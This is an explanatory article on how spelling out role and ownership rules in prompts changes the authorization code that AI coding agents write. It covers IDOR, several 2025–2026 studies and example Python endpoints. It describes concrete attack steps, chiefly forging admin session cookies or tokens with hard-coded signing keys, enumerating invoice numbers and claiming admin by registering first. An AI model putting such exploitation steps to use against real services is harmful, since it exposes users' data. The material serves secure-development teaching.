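# How stating access-control requirements in prompts affects the authorization code that AI models write

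## What an authorization rule is and how a prompt can state it

A web application is a program that runs on a server and answers requests from browsers and other programs. Almost every web application holds data belonging to different people, so its code must decide, for each request, whether the sender may read, change or delete the data involved. People now ask large language models to write whole applications from a prompt, which is a description in ordinary language. The prompt may state who can do what, or it may list only the features and leave the access rules to the model. Most research comparing the resulting code dates from 2025 and 2026.

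### Authentication, authorization and IDOR

An *endpoint* is one address and action that a server offers, such as reading an invoice or deleting it. *Authentication* establishes who is making a request to that endpoint, usually from a password or from a token that the browser received at login. *Authorization* determines whether that person may perform a particular action on a particular object, and an *authorization check* is the code that makes this decision. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a nonprofit that publishes security advice for developers, distinguishes authentication from authorization because a logged-in user often has no right to much of what the system can technically do. Requiring a login is therefore not an authorization check. For example, every customer of a bank can log in, but none of them should see a stranger's account.

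In a service for customers' invoices, "Administrators may delete invoices" is a *role rule*, which grants an action to a class of users. "Customers may read their own invoices" contains an *ownership rule*, which grants an action only to the user who owns the object. Roles alone cannot enforce an ownership rule, because two customers have the same role but must not read each other's invoices. *CWE-862*, the entry for missing authorization in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns of this limit in role-based designs. It also gives the example of a medical record that only the patient and the patient's doctor may open, which fits neither pattern neatly.

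Code that skips the ownership check has an *insecure direct object reference*, or IDOR. OWASP's example is a bank page whose address contains the account number 901. A customer changes the number to 523 and sends the request again. If the server looks up the new number without checking who owns the account, the customer sees someone else's transactions. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a 2023 advisory from Australia's ACSC and the American agencies CISA and NSA, cites a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files as one consequence of such flaws.

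Hiding links to other users' objects does not protect those objects. In the example in MITRE's *CWE-639*, the catalogue entry for this weakness, a page lists only the user's own invoices, but an attacker can bypass the page and request any invoice directly. The three agencies recommend long random identifiers, which are harder to guess, but OWASP considers them insufficient on their own because an unauthorized user who learns an identifier should still be denied the object.

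OWASP therefore advises developers to check permission on every request, for the specific object identified in the request. A single unchecked request can give an attacker access, and AI-written applications sometimes check permission on one endpoint but not on another. OWASP prefers a mechanism that covers the whole application to one that programmers must remember to add to each function. It also recommends denying by default, which means the code refuses any request that no rule allows.

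### Why the right rule is not in the code

By contrast, a programmer can fix SQL injection, the best-known flaw in web applications, without knowing anything about the business. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program pastes a user's search text straight into a query, the user can type text that changes the query. The fix is to pass the text separately, as a parameter, so that the database treats it only as a value to search for.

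*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) shows the two flaws in two endpoints of an invoice application, both of which require a login. One pastes search text into its query, which is a bug in any application. The other fetches an invoice by its number and returns it without comparing the invoice's account with the caller's. The same code would be correct in an application where invoices were shared documents. The query in MITRE's invoice example uses a parameter, which makes it safe from injection, but it still returns any invoice to anyone.

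Duarte and colleagues write authorization as a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), which is true when user *u* may act on resource *r*. Which pairs are permitted depends on the application. The invoice company may well need a third argument, the action, because it might want to let customers read their invoices but not delete them.

This limits what tools can find by reading code. Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published access-control flaws from open-source applications. CodeQL and Semgrep, two established code scanners, found none of them. The researchers' own system found 19. It uses language-model agents to work out what each endpoint should guarantee and then look for a request that would break that guarantee. MITRE's catalogue rates automated code analysis as highly effective for CWE-639 but limited for CWE-862, because some functions are open to everybody by design. The experiment's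 results fit the CWE-862 rating better.

The 19 successes do show that existing code contains clues about authorization. A column called "account" in the invoice table suggests that invoices have owners, but it does not show whether an administrator may edit them. A model building a new application has no existing code to consult, so unless the prompt states the rule, the model has to guess from what similar services usually do. That guess will often be right about whether strangers may read invoices. It is much less reliable about whether customers may delete their own, because reasonable companies differ on that.

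A check can also be present but wrong. In *Suspected Until Inspected*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for a valid check. It must act for the authenticated caller, concern the object that the request touches, end the request when it fails, and be strong enough for the action, so that permission to read does not allow writing. They found a business-intelligence platform that broke the second condition. Before deleting an access token, a credential that lets other programs connect, the code called a permission library to check whether the caller could delete it. But the code gave the library the caller's user number as the token's owner instead of looking up the real owner. Every token therefore appeared to belong to the caller, and any logged-in user who learned a token's identifier could delete it. A quick reader could miss the error because the code uses a permission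 library, checks for the right action and refuses the request when the check fails.

### Four kinds of prompt

Prompts differ in how much of the authorization relation they supply. The sentences below are all for the invoice service.

| Kind of prompt | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Features only | "Build an invoice service with endpoints to read, update, download and delete an invoice." |
| Generic security reminder | "Write secure code." |
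| Named-weakness reminder | "Avoid SQL injection (CWE-89) and authorization bypass through a user-controlled key (CWE-639)." |
| Exact role and ownership rules | "Customers may read, update and download their own invoices and no others; administrators may do all of this with any invoice, and only they may delete." |

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 392 tasks in which models write the server side of an application, uses the first three. The first version of each task contains only the functional description. The second adds one sentence: "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities." The third also lists and describes the weaknesses possible in that particular application. The researchers call this third version an unrealistic oracle, because a developer can seldom foresee every vulnerability in a program that hasn't been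 written. They included it to estimate the most that prompting alone could achieve.

Even naming a weakness in a prompt does not specify who may do what. The description of improper access control in BaxBench refers to "an unauthorized actor", but it cannot identify that actor because the same text is used for every application. A model can learn from it only that someone must be denied access to something. For SQL injection, by contrast, the name of the weakness is nearly all the instruction a model needs.

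Longer reminders can still be generic. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, appended a full section of security requirements to his prompts. One requirement is to authorize access to each resource per user and deny access by default. But the section is identical for a blog, a shop and an administrator's dashboard, and it names no roles or owners, so the model still has to decide who may access what.

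Exact authorization rules can look like ordinary feature descriptions. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two coding agents build an application for managing data-processing jobs. Their prompts include "Users should only see their own jobs" and "Only the job owner can share", and they require every administrator endpoint to answer regular users with a 403, the standard web code for "forbidden". Ong and Vikati describe these prompts as specifying features and leaving security choices open. That is fair for matters like password storage, but the prompts are quite specific about authorization. The word "own" in a list of features is enough to state an ownership rule, so a prompt that never mentions security may still contain one.

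An exactly worded rule can also be incomplete. The same prompts let a job's owner share it by entering an email address, which the application adds to a list. They don't state whether the person at that address may then open the job, though the earlier sentence about users seeing only their own jobs suggests they may not. An agent has to choose, and a tester who expected the other choice would report a bug.

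### The task prompt and repository instructions

A developer can state an authorization rule in the *task prompt*, the message that asks for a particular piece of work. For example, the prompt might be "Add a download endpoint for invoices; only the owner and administrators may use it." The developer can instead put the rule in *repository instructions*, a file kept with the project's code. A coding agent, meaning a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, reads this file before it works on the project. A rule in the file would be more general, such as "On every invoice endpoint, let administrators do everything, let owners do everything except delete, and refuse everyone else."

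AGENTS.md is an open format for such files, used in more than 60,000 open-source projects. It is plain text with no required fields, and its official site lists security considerations among the popular sections. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, its agent Codex reads these files before doing any work. Anthropic's agent Claude Code loads a counterpart called CLAUDE.md at the start of every conversation.

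A rule in the file remains available to later sessions, whereas a rule in a task prompt reaches only one. If a colleague asks months later for an endpoint that exports invoices and doesn't mention access, a new session will have only the file to go by. But a file carries less weight than a direct request. In the AGENTS.md format, explicit user prompts override the file, and in a large project the file closest to the code being edited takes precedence over one higher up. Anthropic warns that Claude treats CLAUDE.md as context, "not enforced configuration", and adds that Claude follows specific, concise instructions more consistently.

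When a customer's request arrives, the server runs the code that the agent wrote and does not use the prompt or the file, so stating a rule in either place does not protect any data by itself.

### An invoice service that is too loose and too strict

The invoice company has decided that an invoice's owner may do everything except delete it, another customer may do nothing with it, and an administrator may do everything. Four endpoints and three callers make 12 cases, 7 allowed and 5 forbidden. All three callers have logged in, so they have already passed authentication.

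Here is a Python program that a model might write. Each block is one endpoint, `@login_required` blocks anyone who has not logged in, and `abort(403)` refuses the request. Functions such as `get_invoice` and `send_pdf` stand for routine code defined elsewhere.

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def read_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = get_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice.owner_id != current_user.id:   # administrators fail this too
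        abort(403)
    return show(invoice)

@app.put("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def update_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = get_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice.owner_id != current_user.id:   # administrators fail this too
        abort(403)
    return save_changes(invoice, request.json)

@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>/pdf")
@login_required
def download_invoice(invoice_id):
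    invoice = get_invoice(invoice_id)         # no authorization check
    return send_pdf(invoice)

@app.delete("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def delete_invoice(invoice_id):
    if not current_user.is_admin:
        abort(403)
    return remove(get_invoice(invoice_id))
```

The table gives the intended answer in each case and marks where the program departs from it.

| Caller | Read | Update | Download | Delete |
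|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | allow | allow | allow | refuse |
| Another customer | refuse | refuse | refuse (**program allows**) | refuse |
| Administrator | allow (**program refuses**) | allow (**program refuses**) | allow | allow |

The *rate of wrongly allowed requests* is the share of forbidden requests that the program carries out, here 1 of 5, or 20%. The *rate of wrongly refused requests* is the share of allowed requests that it refuses, here 2 of 7, or about 29%. Refusing requests that the intended rules allow is called *over-restriction*, and researchers have also found it in AI-written code. A single accuracy score, here 9 of 12, or 75%, would not show that the program errs in both directions.

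Neither rate measures how much harm the errors cause. The one wrongly allowed case applies to every customer and every invoice, so anyone with an account could download all of the company's invoices by trying invoice numbers in order. The two wrongly refused cases stop an administrator from opening or correcting a customer's invoice.

The strict half might come about when a prompt leaves out administrators. A model told to authorize access per user, as in Andročec's security section, could reasonably write only the ownership comparison, because that instruction doesn't mention them. OWASP makes a related observation that programmers on large projects easily miss role checks or get them wrong, allowing too much access in some places and too little in others.

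The corrected version puts the decision in one function, and all four endpoints get their invoice through it.

```python
OWNER_ACTIONS = {"read", "update", "download"}

def invoice_for(action, invoice_id):
    invoice = get_invoice(invoice_id)
    is_owner = invoice.owner_id == current_user.id
    if current_user.is_admin or (is_owner and action in OWNER_ACTIONS):
        return invoice
    abort(403)

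@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def read_invoice(invoice_id):
    return show(invoice_for("read", invoice_id))

@app.put("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def update_invoice(invoice_id):
    return save_changes(invoice_for("update", invoice_id), request.json)

@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>/pdf")
@login_required
def download_invoice(invoice_id):
    return send_pdf(invoice_for("download", invoice_id))

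@app.delete("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def delete_invoice(invoice_id):
    return remove(invoice_for("delete", invoice_id))
```

Both rates are now zero. If the company later adds a refund action, customers cannot use it until someone adds it to `OWNER_ACTIONS`, which is a small example of denial by default. Developers must still make sure every endpoint goes through the authorization decision, because a new one could call `get_invoice` directly and skip it. OWASP prefers controls that apply to the whole application for this reason.

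The faulty program shows why the choice of test requests matters. A *functional test* confirms that legitimate use works. A suite made only of the 7 allowed requests would expose the two refusals of the administrator. It would not expose the missing check on the download endpoint, because the owner and the administrator are both entitled to the file and the check matters only when someone else requests it. Many developers would test only the owner's account, where all three allowed requests succeed, and would find neither error.

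A suite made only of the 5 forbidden requests catches the stranger's download but misses the wrongly refused administrator, because every test in it expects a refusal. A program that refused every request would pass this suite even though it refused all 7 allowed requests. A program that only required a login would pass every functional test but allow all 5 forbidden requests.

OWASP's procedure avoids both problems. Developers list the types of user, the resources and the operations, decide on each combination during design, and write tests that check the code against those decisions. Somebody has to supply those decisions. Andročec notes that scanners that probe a running application cannot determine the intended access rules, and he tested for IDOR with purpose-written scripts, recording beside each test what a secure program should do. A scanner can request another user's invoice and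 receive the PDF, but without the company's rules it cannot determine whether that is a breach or a shared document.

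## Six applications built with and without a general security section

In an August 2026 study, Andročec tested his long generic reminder by having Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, build six web applications twice. The applications included a blog, a shop, an administrator's dashboard and a task-management service. The two prompts for each application were identical except that one ended with the reminder as a security section. The agent wrote each of the twelve programs in a single round, with no review or correction afterwards.

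The security section's first item requires the program to authenticate every request, check authorization for each user, and deny access by default. The model still had to infer the roles and owners from the feature description, which was the same in both prompts. If the description of the dashboard implied that only administrators should use it, both prompts included that information. The comparison therefore measures what a general instruction adds to any access rules the features already suggest.

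### Four ways of looking for flaws

Andročec analyzed the programs in four ways. He used static analysis tools to flag suspicious patterns in the code without running it, and dependency checkers to compare the programs' outside packages with lists of versions known to be vulnerable. He used dynamic scanners to send requests to the running programs and examine the responses. He also tested the programs by hand, using his custom scripts for IDOR.

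Together these methods produced 85 candidate flaws, of which he confirmed 75 and rejected 10 as false alarms. The most severe scanner alert, for SQL injection, was one of the false alarms. The code used parameterized queries, and a tool built to exploit SQL injection could not reproduce the problem. Only manual testing found the most severe real flaw. Static analysis alone found 28 of the confirmed flaws, dynamic scanning alone found 24, and manual testing alone found 11. More than one method found the other 12.

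The versions without the security section had 51 confirmed findings, and the versions with it had 24. In every pair, the version with the section had fewer findings.

| Confirmed findings | App 1 | App 2 (tasks) | App 3 | App 4 | App 5 | App 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the section | 10 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 51 |
| With the section | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 24 |

The difference in severity was even larger, with both Critical findings and all 11 High findings in versions without the section. Most findings in the other versions were minor configuration problems. Some of these arose because Andročec ran both versions of each application in the same deliberately unhardened container, so they count equally in both totals. The difference of 27 came from the applications' own code: hard-coded secrets, missing or forgeable logins, passwords stored as plain text, missing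 access control, and functions that wrote files to any location or fetched any web address a user specified.

### The eleven access-control findings

Eleven of the 75 confirmed findings fall under broken access control, a category in OWASP's list of the ten main risks to web applications. The category is much broader than authorization checks. OWASP's *A01:2021* (2021) maps 34 kinds of weakness to it, including IDOR but also cross-site request forgery and path traversal, which a programmer can fix without knowing which users own which data. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request that the user never intended. A correct authorization check would still allow the request, because the user is entitled to perform the action. In path traversal, an attacker supplies a file name such as `../../settings` to get out of the folder that the program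 meant to use.

The paper does not split the eleven findings by prompt version or by type. Even if all eleven were in versions without the security section, at least 16 of the 27 findings that separate the two groups would have to come from other categories.

One of the serious flaws that Andročec describes was a path traversal that let a user write files outside the intended folder. Another was an administrator's log that anyone could read without logging in. The exposed log was mainly an authentication failure, though keeping out ordinary users who had logged in would also require a role check. None of the serious flaws he describes is a clear case of one user reaching another's data through a missing ownership check. Both flaws were absent or less severe in the versions built with the general security section. Andročec also lists missing access control among the differences between versions,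 so the section probably led the model to add some checks it would otherwise have left out, but how many of them were ownership checks is unknown.

### How a forged session defeats a role check

Both Critical findings came from secrets written into the code. In the task service, an attacker could make a valid login token for any user. In application 6, an attacker could forge an administrator's session.

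A server handles each request separately, so after login it gives the browser a cookie or token that identifies the user and is signed with a secret key. The browser sends this back with every later request. According to the documentation for Flask, a widely used Python framework, users can read the cookie but cannot modify it unless they know the key. Anyone who knows the key can forge a cookie for any account, and the server will accept it.

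Suppose the invoice service stored the user's identity in such a cookie and contained this line:

```python
app.secret_key = "dev-secret"   # whoever learns or guesses this can sign cookies
```

The service's delete endpoint rejects anyone who is not an administrator, as the company wants. But an attacker who knows the signing key can sign a cookie that identifies them as the administrator and ask to delete an invoice. The server verifies the signature and loads the administrator's account, so the role check works as written but allows the deletion. Ownership checks fail in the same way, because an attacker can sign a cookie that identifies them as another customer and gain access to that customer's invoices.

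The same attack succeeded in *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), for which a researcher at the security company Invicti generated 20,656 applications with various models. GPT-5 wrote a restaurant-ordering application that correctly required an administrator to manage orders, but the key for signing login tokens was "supersecretjwt", the one GPT-5 chose most often. The researcher logged in as a customer, changed "customer" to "admin" in the token, signed it with that key and got into the administrator's dashboard. An attacker may not need to see the code, because models reuse the same few keys. For example, 1,182 of the applications contained "supersecretkey" somewhere.

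These flaws are common partly because a login works normally with any key, so a functional test won't reveal a bad one. Exposed secrets made up nearly half of the critical findings in 28 applications that the security company Theori built with AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026). The article traces these secrets to quick-start templates in the models' training data. Flask's introductory example sets its key in the source code, although Flask's *Configuration Handling* page warns developers not to reveal the key when committing code.

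The fix is to generate a random key and store it outside the code. Like the fix for SQL injection, it doesn't depend on what the application does. The disappearance of both Critical findings is therefore good evidence that the security section improved authentication, but not that the model chose the right roles and owners.

### One run and one rater

Andročec generated each version only once, and an agent can write different code each time it receives the same prompt. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) measured this variation in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They took 70 flaws that agents had introduced into real applications, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked an agent for the same feature again, with three identical runs under each of eight configurations. In 123 of the 560 combinations of flaw and configuration (22%), the flaw came back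 in some of the three runs but not others. A difference between the two programs in any one of Andročec's pairs could therefore easily be due to chance.

All six pairs favored the security section, which is harder to attribute to luck. If the section had no effect and each pair were equally likely to go either way, this would happen about once in 64 tries. Andročec applied no significance test because he thought the sample was too small for one to be useful, but the overall direction is probably real. That reasoning applies only to the total number of findings. For a particular flaw, such as the forgeable administrator session, the comparison is between just one program with the section and one without, and a second run of the plain prompt might have produced a safe key.

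A consistent bias in judging the findings would also push all six pairs the same way. Andročec assigned severities and categories alone, so there is no measure of agreement between raters. When Deng and colleagues audited 200 deployed applications, two of them independently reviewed each remaining candidate flaw and kept only those that both considered exploitable. Their agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some of Andročec's findings, such as a server accepting a forged token, require little judgment, but it takes much more to decide whether a missing check is a flaw or a reasonable reading of an unstated rule.

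### What the counts leave out

Andročec merged findings by class, so a flaw that appears on twenty endpoints of an application counts once. An invoice service with no ownership check on reading, updating or downloading would have one finding, and so would a service that lacked the check only on downloading. If the security section had led the model to protect two of the three endpoints, the count would not have changed, so the study cannot detect partial coverage.

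Results from six applications built for an experiment may also not apply to larger ones. In Theori's tests, IDOR made up 11% of the findings in small applications but 28% in a large content-management system that the agents had rewritten from older code. Help Net Security explains that a single ownership check is easy to write, but applying a rule across hundreds of endpoints tends to leave a few gaps.

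Andročec checked that features worked with only a smoke test, a quick confirmation that a program runs and does roughly what it should. A shared set of functional tests would have compared the two versions in detail. Without one, a version with the security section could have refused an administrator's requests or left out a feature and still scored better. Leaving out features even helps the score, because there is less code in which to find a flaw.

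### The follow-up with 400 applications

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) addressed the small sample and the reliance on a single assistant. In November, it extended the comparison to 100 specifications, and Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each built all of them with and without a paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph reduced findings per application by 35% (95% confidence interval: 29% to 40%), and the effect was similar for both agents. Each combination was still run only once, but with 200 pairs, the overall drop is very unlikely to be due to luck.

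The larger study is less informative about authorization than the small one. Its findings are scanner alerts, filtered for known false alarms, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit them. One of the scanners was Semgrep, which missed every access-control flaw in the test by Duarte and colleagues. The study has no manual tests that could have compared a program's behavior with its intended rules, and no separate result for authorization.

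The two studies also measured different improvements. Most of the larger study's 35% reduction came from problems a scanner can detect from outside, such as missing security headers, unsafe cookie settings and overly detailed error messages. In the first study, header problems showed no net change. But the larger study supports the first study's result for the applications' own code, where high-severity findings fell from 103 to 54.

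It also contradicted the most striking result, that applications built with the section had no High findings. Across the 400 applications, high-severity findings rose from 301 to 398 with the security paragraph. The agents used roughly twice as many outside packages with it, often to hash passwords or store sessions, and some of those packages relied on others with known flaws. Warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344, although the number of warnings per package did not increase.

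The agents added some of these packages because they treated the security requirements as features to build. The new paragraph's general ownership rule, "users can act only on their own resources", can lead an agent to add logins to an application that does not need them. Twenty of the Node.js specifications mentioned no users, accounts, roles or sessions. In 38 comparable pairs of applications built from them, 36 of the applications built with the security paragraph included an authentication or session package, compared with 17 of those built without it.

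Andročec contrasts his results with those of *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found that short hints about vulnerabilities did not make agents' code secure. In his first study, he tentatively suggested that a full list of requirements may work where short hints do not. In the second, he proposed that such a list helps more when an agent is choosing the defaults for a new application than when it is changing an existing one.

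The experiment by Deng and colleagues counts against both explanations. Their agents were working on existing projects, and adding that the code should be "ready for production" cut the share of runs that brought a flaw back from 25.7% to 11.0%. A longer prompt with detailed technical instructions raised the share to 45.7%. The researchers think the agents followed those instructions more literally and used less of their own judgment about security. None of the prompts included the security requirement at stake, so the experiment did not test the effect of adding details about who may do what.

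## Exact role and ownership rules given to Claude Code and Codex

Ong and Vikati included access rules in the prompts they used in April 2026, then attacked the finished applications to test whether the rules held. The applications passed almost every authorization test they describe. But they did not build the same applications without the rules, so the study measures how well agents follow access rules, not how much stating them helps.

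### Six prompts and 33 tests

Each session started from a small project for managing data-processing jobs. The agent, either Claude Code running Opus 4.6 or Codex running GPT-5.4, received six prompts in sequence and added to its own earlier code each time. It worked without human approval.

The first prompt asked for registration and login, required a valid login token on every jobs endpoint, and limited users to seeing their own jobs. The second added file uploads and a download endpoint that returns a file to the job's owner. The third added a search that returns only the user's own jobs. The fourth added an administrator role with endpoints for listing users, deleting a user and viewing statistics, and required a 403 response for everyone else. The fifth let only a job's owner share it. It also added a webhook, an endpoint that another company's server calls, and required it to reject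 messages without a valid signature. The sixth asked the agents to prepare the application for production and added no rules about users.

Each agent built the service three times in FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times in Next.js, a TypeScript framework, for a total of 12 applications. Ong and Vikati then ran 33 scripted tests against every application, with fixed pass conditions and no language model as judge. Of these, 25 tests checked requirements stated in the prompts, such as the 403 for ordinary users. The other 8 checked for hardening that nobody had requested, such as slowing down repeated failed logins.

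Claude Code passed 84.7% of the tests of stated requirements, and Codex passed 83.3%. On tests of unrequested hardening, they passed 41.7% and 39.6%. None of the eight hardening tests concerns who may do what, so the difference does not show the benefit of stating an access rule. Both agents passed three of the eight in every session: they hid which email addresses had accounts, blocked path traversal and handled negative page numbers. They failed four in every session, one for limiting login attempts and three for separate security headers. They passed the last test, rejecting a one-character password, in 3 of the 12 sessions. Counting the three headers as one test would have raised the hardening scores to 55.6% and 52.8%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which extras Ong and Vikati chose to look for.

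### The authorization tests on their own

The scores on stated requirements also combine very different kinds of requirements. Ong and Vikati give each agent's pass rate in six categories. Each agent faced 150 tests of stated requirements, 25 in each of six applications, and only one set of category sizes fits all the published percentages. They also identify the failures on FastAPI, where neither agent capped the number of search results per page and Codex failed the password storage test. These details are enough to calculate the number of failures in each category for both agents combined.

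| Category | Failures on FastAPI | Failures on Next.js |
|---|---|---|
| Admin access control | 0 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Authentication and sessions, including one IDOR test | 3 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| File upload | 0 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Webhook verification | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Production configuration | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Search | 6 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| All | 9 of 150 | 39 of 150 |

Claude Code scored 94.4% on admin access control and Codex scored 100%. There were three tests in each of six applications, and Claude Code passed 17 of the 18. The one failure was in a Next.js application that passed its other two admin tests. This is too little evidence for Ong and Vikati's conclusion that Codex is better at admin access control. Even if the 18 tests were independent, one failure would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 27%. One failure can still be serious, since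 these endpoints list and delete users.

Ong and Vikati name only one ownership test, "IDOR prevented", and they don't report its pass rate separately. They group it with five other tests, including whether the server rejects expired tokens and whether it stores passwords as plain text. The ownership test must have passed in all six FastAPI applications, because the only failures there concerned page size and passwords. On Next.js, Claude Code failed two tests in this group and Codex failed four, and any of these could have been the ownership test. It therefore passed in at least 7 of the 12 applications and possibly in all of them.

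FastAPI applications passed 92% to 96% of the tests of stated requirements, and Next.js applications averaged 73% to 75%. The gap was 23 points for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, though Ong and Vikati describe it simply as 23 points. They attribute about half of it to six tests that are easier to pass with FastAPI because it and its usual companion packages check the format of incoming data, handle uploaded files and apply cross-origin rules, which tell a browser which other websites' pages may read the server's responses. In Next.js the agents had to write these parts themselves. Two of Claude Code's three Next.js applications accepted a program file where only data files were allowed, and two of Codex's mishandled the preliminary request that a browser sends before some cross-origin calls.

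The other half of the gap, about 12 points, remained after the researchers excluded those six tests. They attributed it to the agents writing weaker code when the framework did less for them. Very little of this remainder can involve authorization, because at least 32 of the 39 Next.js failures fell outside the admin and authentication categories. None of the FastAPI features that Ong and Vikati credit decides which user may open which job, so the agents had to write that check in either framework.

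These figures may overstate how well the agents did, because an endpoint that fails for everyone also passes a test in which an attacker should fail. In Ong and Vikati's table of sessions, which has a separate column for function, all six Next.js applications fail and all six FastAPI applications pass. The FastAPI results are therefore better evidence that the agents wrote working authorization checks.

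The prompts also made the ownership rule easy to follow. Besides including a general sentence about users seeing their own jobs, Ong and Vikati repeated the restriction when they asked for the download, search and share endpoints. An agent building any of these had the rule in its current prompt and did not have to rely on an instruction from several prompts earlier. The application was also small, with 15 endpoints. Help Net Security reported that Theori found ownership flaws made up a larger share of the problems in a big application.

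The scanners did not catch the failures. Semgrep, Bandit and two dependency checkers reported no problems in any of the 12 applications, including the one that failed an admin test.

### The prompts as an access policy

The table shows the access policy for jobs that the six prompts together define. "Open" means that the prompts' wording does not settle the answer.

| Action | Owner | Another ordinary user | Administrator who is not the owner | Person the owner shared the job with |
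|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a job | allow | refuse | open | open |
| Upload a file to it | allow | refuse | open | open |
| Download its file | allow | refuse | open | open |
| Find it by searching | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Share it | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The first two columns are complete, although only the word "their" in "for their jobs" implies that the service should refuse uploads to other users' jobs. Read strictly, "see" could also cover only reading a job, not editing or deleting it. If the service offers those actions, the agent has to assume that the rule extends to them.

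The administrator column is uncertain partly because of the order of the prompts. Ong and Vikati limited users to their own jobs in the first prompt and introduced administrators in the fourth. Taken literally, the rule also covers administrators, because an administrator is a user with a different value in the role field, and none of the three admin endpoints involves jobs. But many real services let support staff open customers' records, so it would not be strange for an agent to add an exception for administrators.

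This also affects the ownership test. The test suite registers one administrator and one ordinary user and gives each of them a job. Clearly, the server should refuse if the ordinary user requests the administrator's job. If the administrator requests the ordinary user's job, the right response depends on whether administrators may access other users' jobs, which Ong and Vikati never specified in the prompts. Their short description of the test could refer to either request.

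The open cells in the last column come from the sharing rule, which adds the recipient's email address to a list but does not explicitly grant that person any access. If the agent writes no code that reads the list, sharing a job has no effect. A developer who wanted sharing to work would presumably let the recipient open the job, but would still have to decide whether the recipient may also download the file and whether the owner can revoke access later.

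Letting recipients in would also create an authentication problem. The registration prompt specifies an email address and a password but does not require the application to confirm that the address belongs to the person registering. If an owner shared a job with a colleague who had no account yet, anyone who guessed the colleague's address could register with it and open the job. The authorization check would work as written, because the caller's address would be on the list.

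The prompts let an administrator delete a user but don't specify what happens to that user's jobs. They also require SQLite, a small database that by default can reuse a deleted row's ID for a new row. If the agent identifies owners by that ID and leaves the old jobs in place, the next person to register could become their owner.

Ong and Vikati could have closed most of these gaps with a few more sentences, such as "Administrators may view any job but not change it" and "A person with a confirmed address on a job's list may view the job and download its file, but may not share it." Noticing that such sentences are missing is much harder than writing them, because whoever writes the prompt has to go through the actions and the kinds of caller one by one.

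### The first person to register becomes administrator

One of the access rules is risky because it is complete and the agents can follow it exactly. The fourth prompt makes the first registered user an administrator automatically. An agent might write it like this:

```python
@app.post("/auth/register")
def register(email, password):
    role = "admin" if count_users() == 0 else "user"   # the first caller may be a stranger
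    return add_user(email, hash_password(password), role)
```

Making the first person to register an administrator is convenient on a developer's own computer, where the developer registers first. But the sixth prompt prepares the application for production, where the registration endpoint has to be open to the public. If the application starts there with an empty database, a stranger who registers before the developer can list and delete every later user. The tests cannot detect this problem because they use the same rule to create their own administrator, and a safer agent that refused to implement the rule would have failed them.

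The code can also make two people administrators if they register at the same moment, because there may be no users yet when it checks each registration. And if the administrators delete every account, including their own, the next person to register becomes an administrator.

Deng and colleagues call this kind of cause an insecure instruction, meaning that the specification asks for something unsafe and the agent follows it. In one case, a project's CLAUDE.md file told the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each letter along the alphabet, and the agent did so. They traced 9 of 1,186 flaws to such instructions, but they could recognize one only if the project's files or comments had preserved it. A rule typed into a chat, like the one about the first user, would usually not appear in either.

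Ong and Vikati call both agents "literal" and attribute most of the security gaps to gaps in the prompts. That explanation is consistent with the missing login limits and headers. For access rules, it means whoever writes the prompt is responsible for mistakes in the policy as well as omissions.

### Naming roles without stating what they may do

Datadog Security Labs' *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026) used a much vaguer prompt for a small document portal. The prompt lists the technologies to use and features such as "Multiple user roles". It then describes users who log in, upload files, search documents and comment, while "admins manage users".

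The item "Multiple user roles" is a loose role rule and the only access rule in the prompt. It requires the agent to give each user a label but doesn't define what each label permits. Nothing in the prompt determines whether one user may open a document that another uploaded.

The researcher gave the prompt to Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, Composer 2.5 in the code editor Cursor, and GPT 5.5 in Codex. Each model built the portal once in its default mode and once in plan mode, in which the agent proposes a design and asks for approval before it writes code. When an agent offered a choice, the researcher took the recommended option or the first one. Claude's code-review tool, running Sonnet 5, then reviewed all six programs and ranked the problems. Its main findings about access and identity were as follows.

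| Model | Default mode | Plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | IDOR on viewing and downloading documents | IDOR on documents; deleted or disabled users keep access until their login token expires |
| Composer 2.5 | IDOR on viewing, downloading and commenting; a token stays valid after the user's role changes | IDOR on documents and comments; anyone can forge a login if the operator forgets to set the signing key; disabled users keep access until their token expires |
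| GPT 5.5 | IDOR on viewing and commenting; outside production mode, the server's response reveals the token for resetting a password | IDOR on viewing, downloading and commenting; people registering at the same moment can gain administrator rights |

All six applications let any logged-in user open other people's documents, and plan mode made no difference. During planning, the agents asked about choices such as the web framework, the database library and where to host the site, but none asked who should be able to read a document.

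Datadog Security Labs calls this a critical vulnerability in every application. The researcher then reread the prompt and found that it had never restricted documents to their owners, which makes the verdict debatable. A portal where people search and comment on documents could well be a shared library, and comments would have little purpose if only the uploader could see the document.

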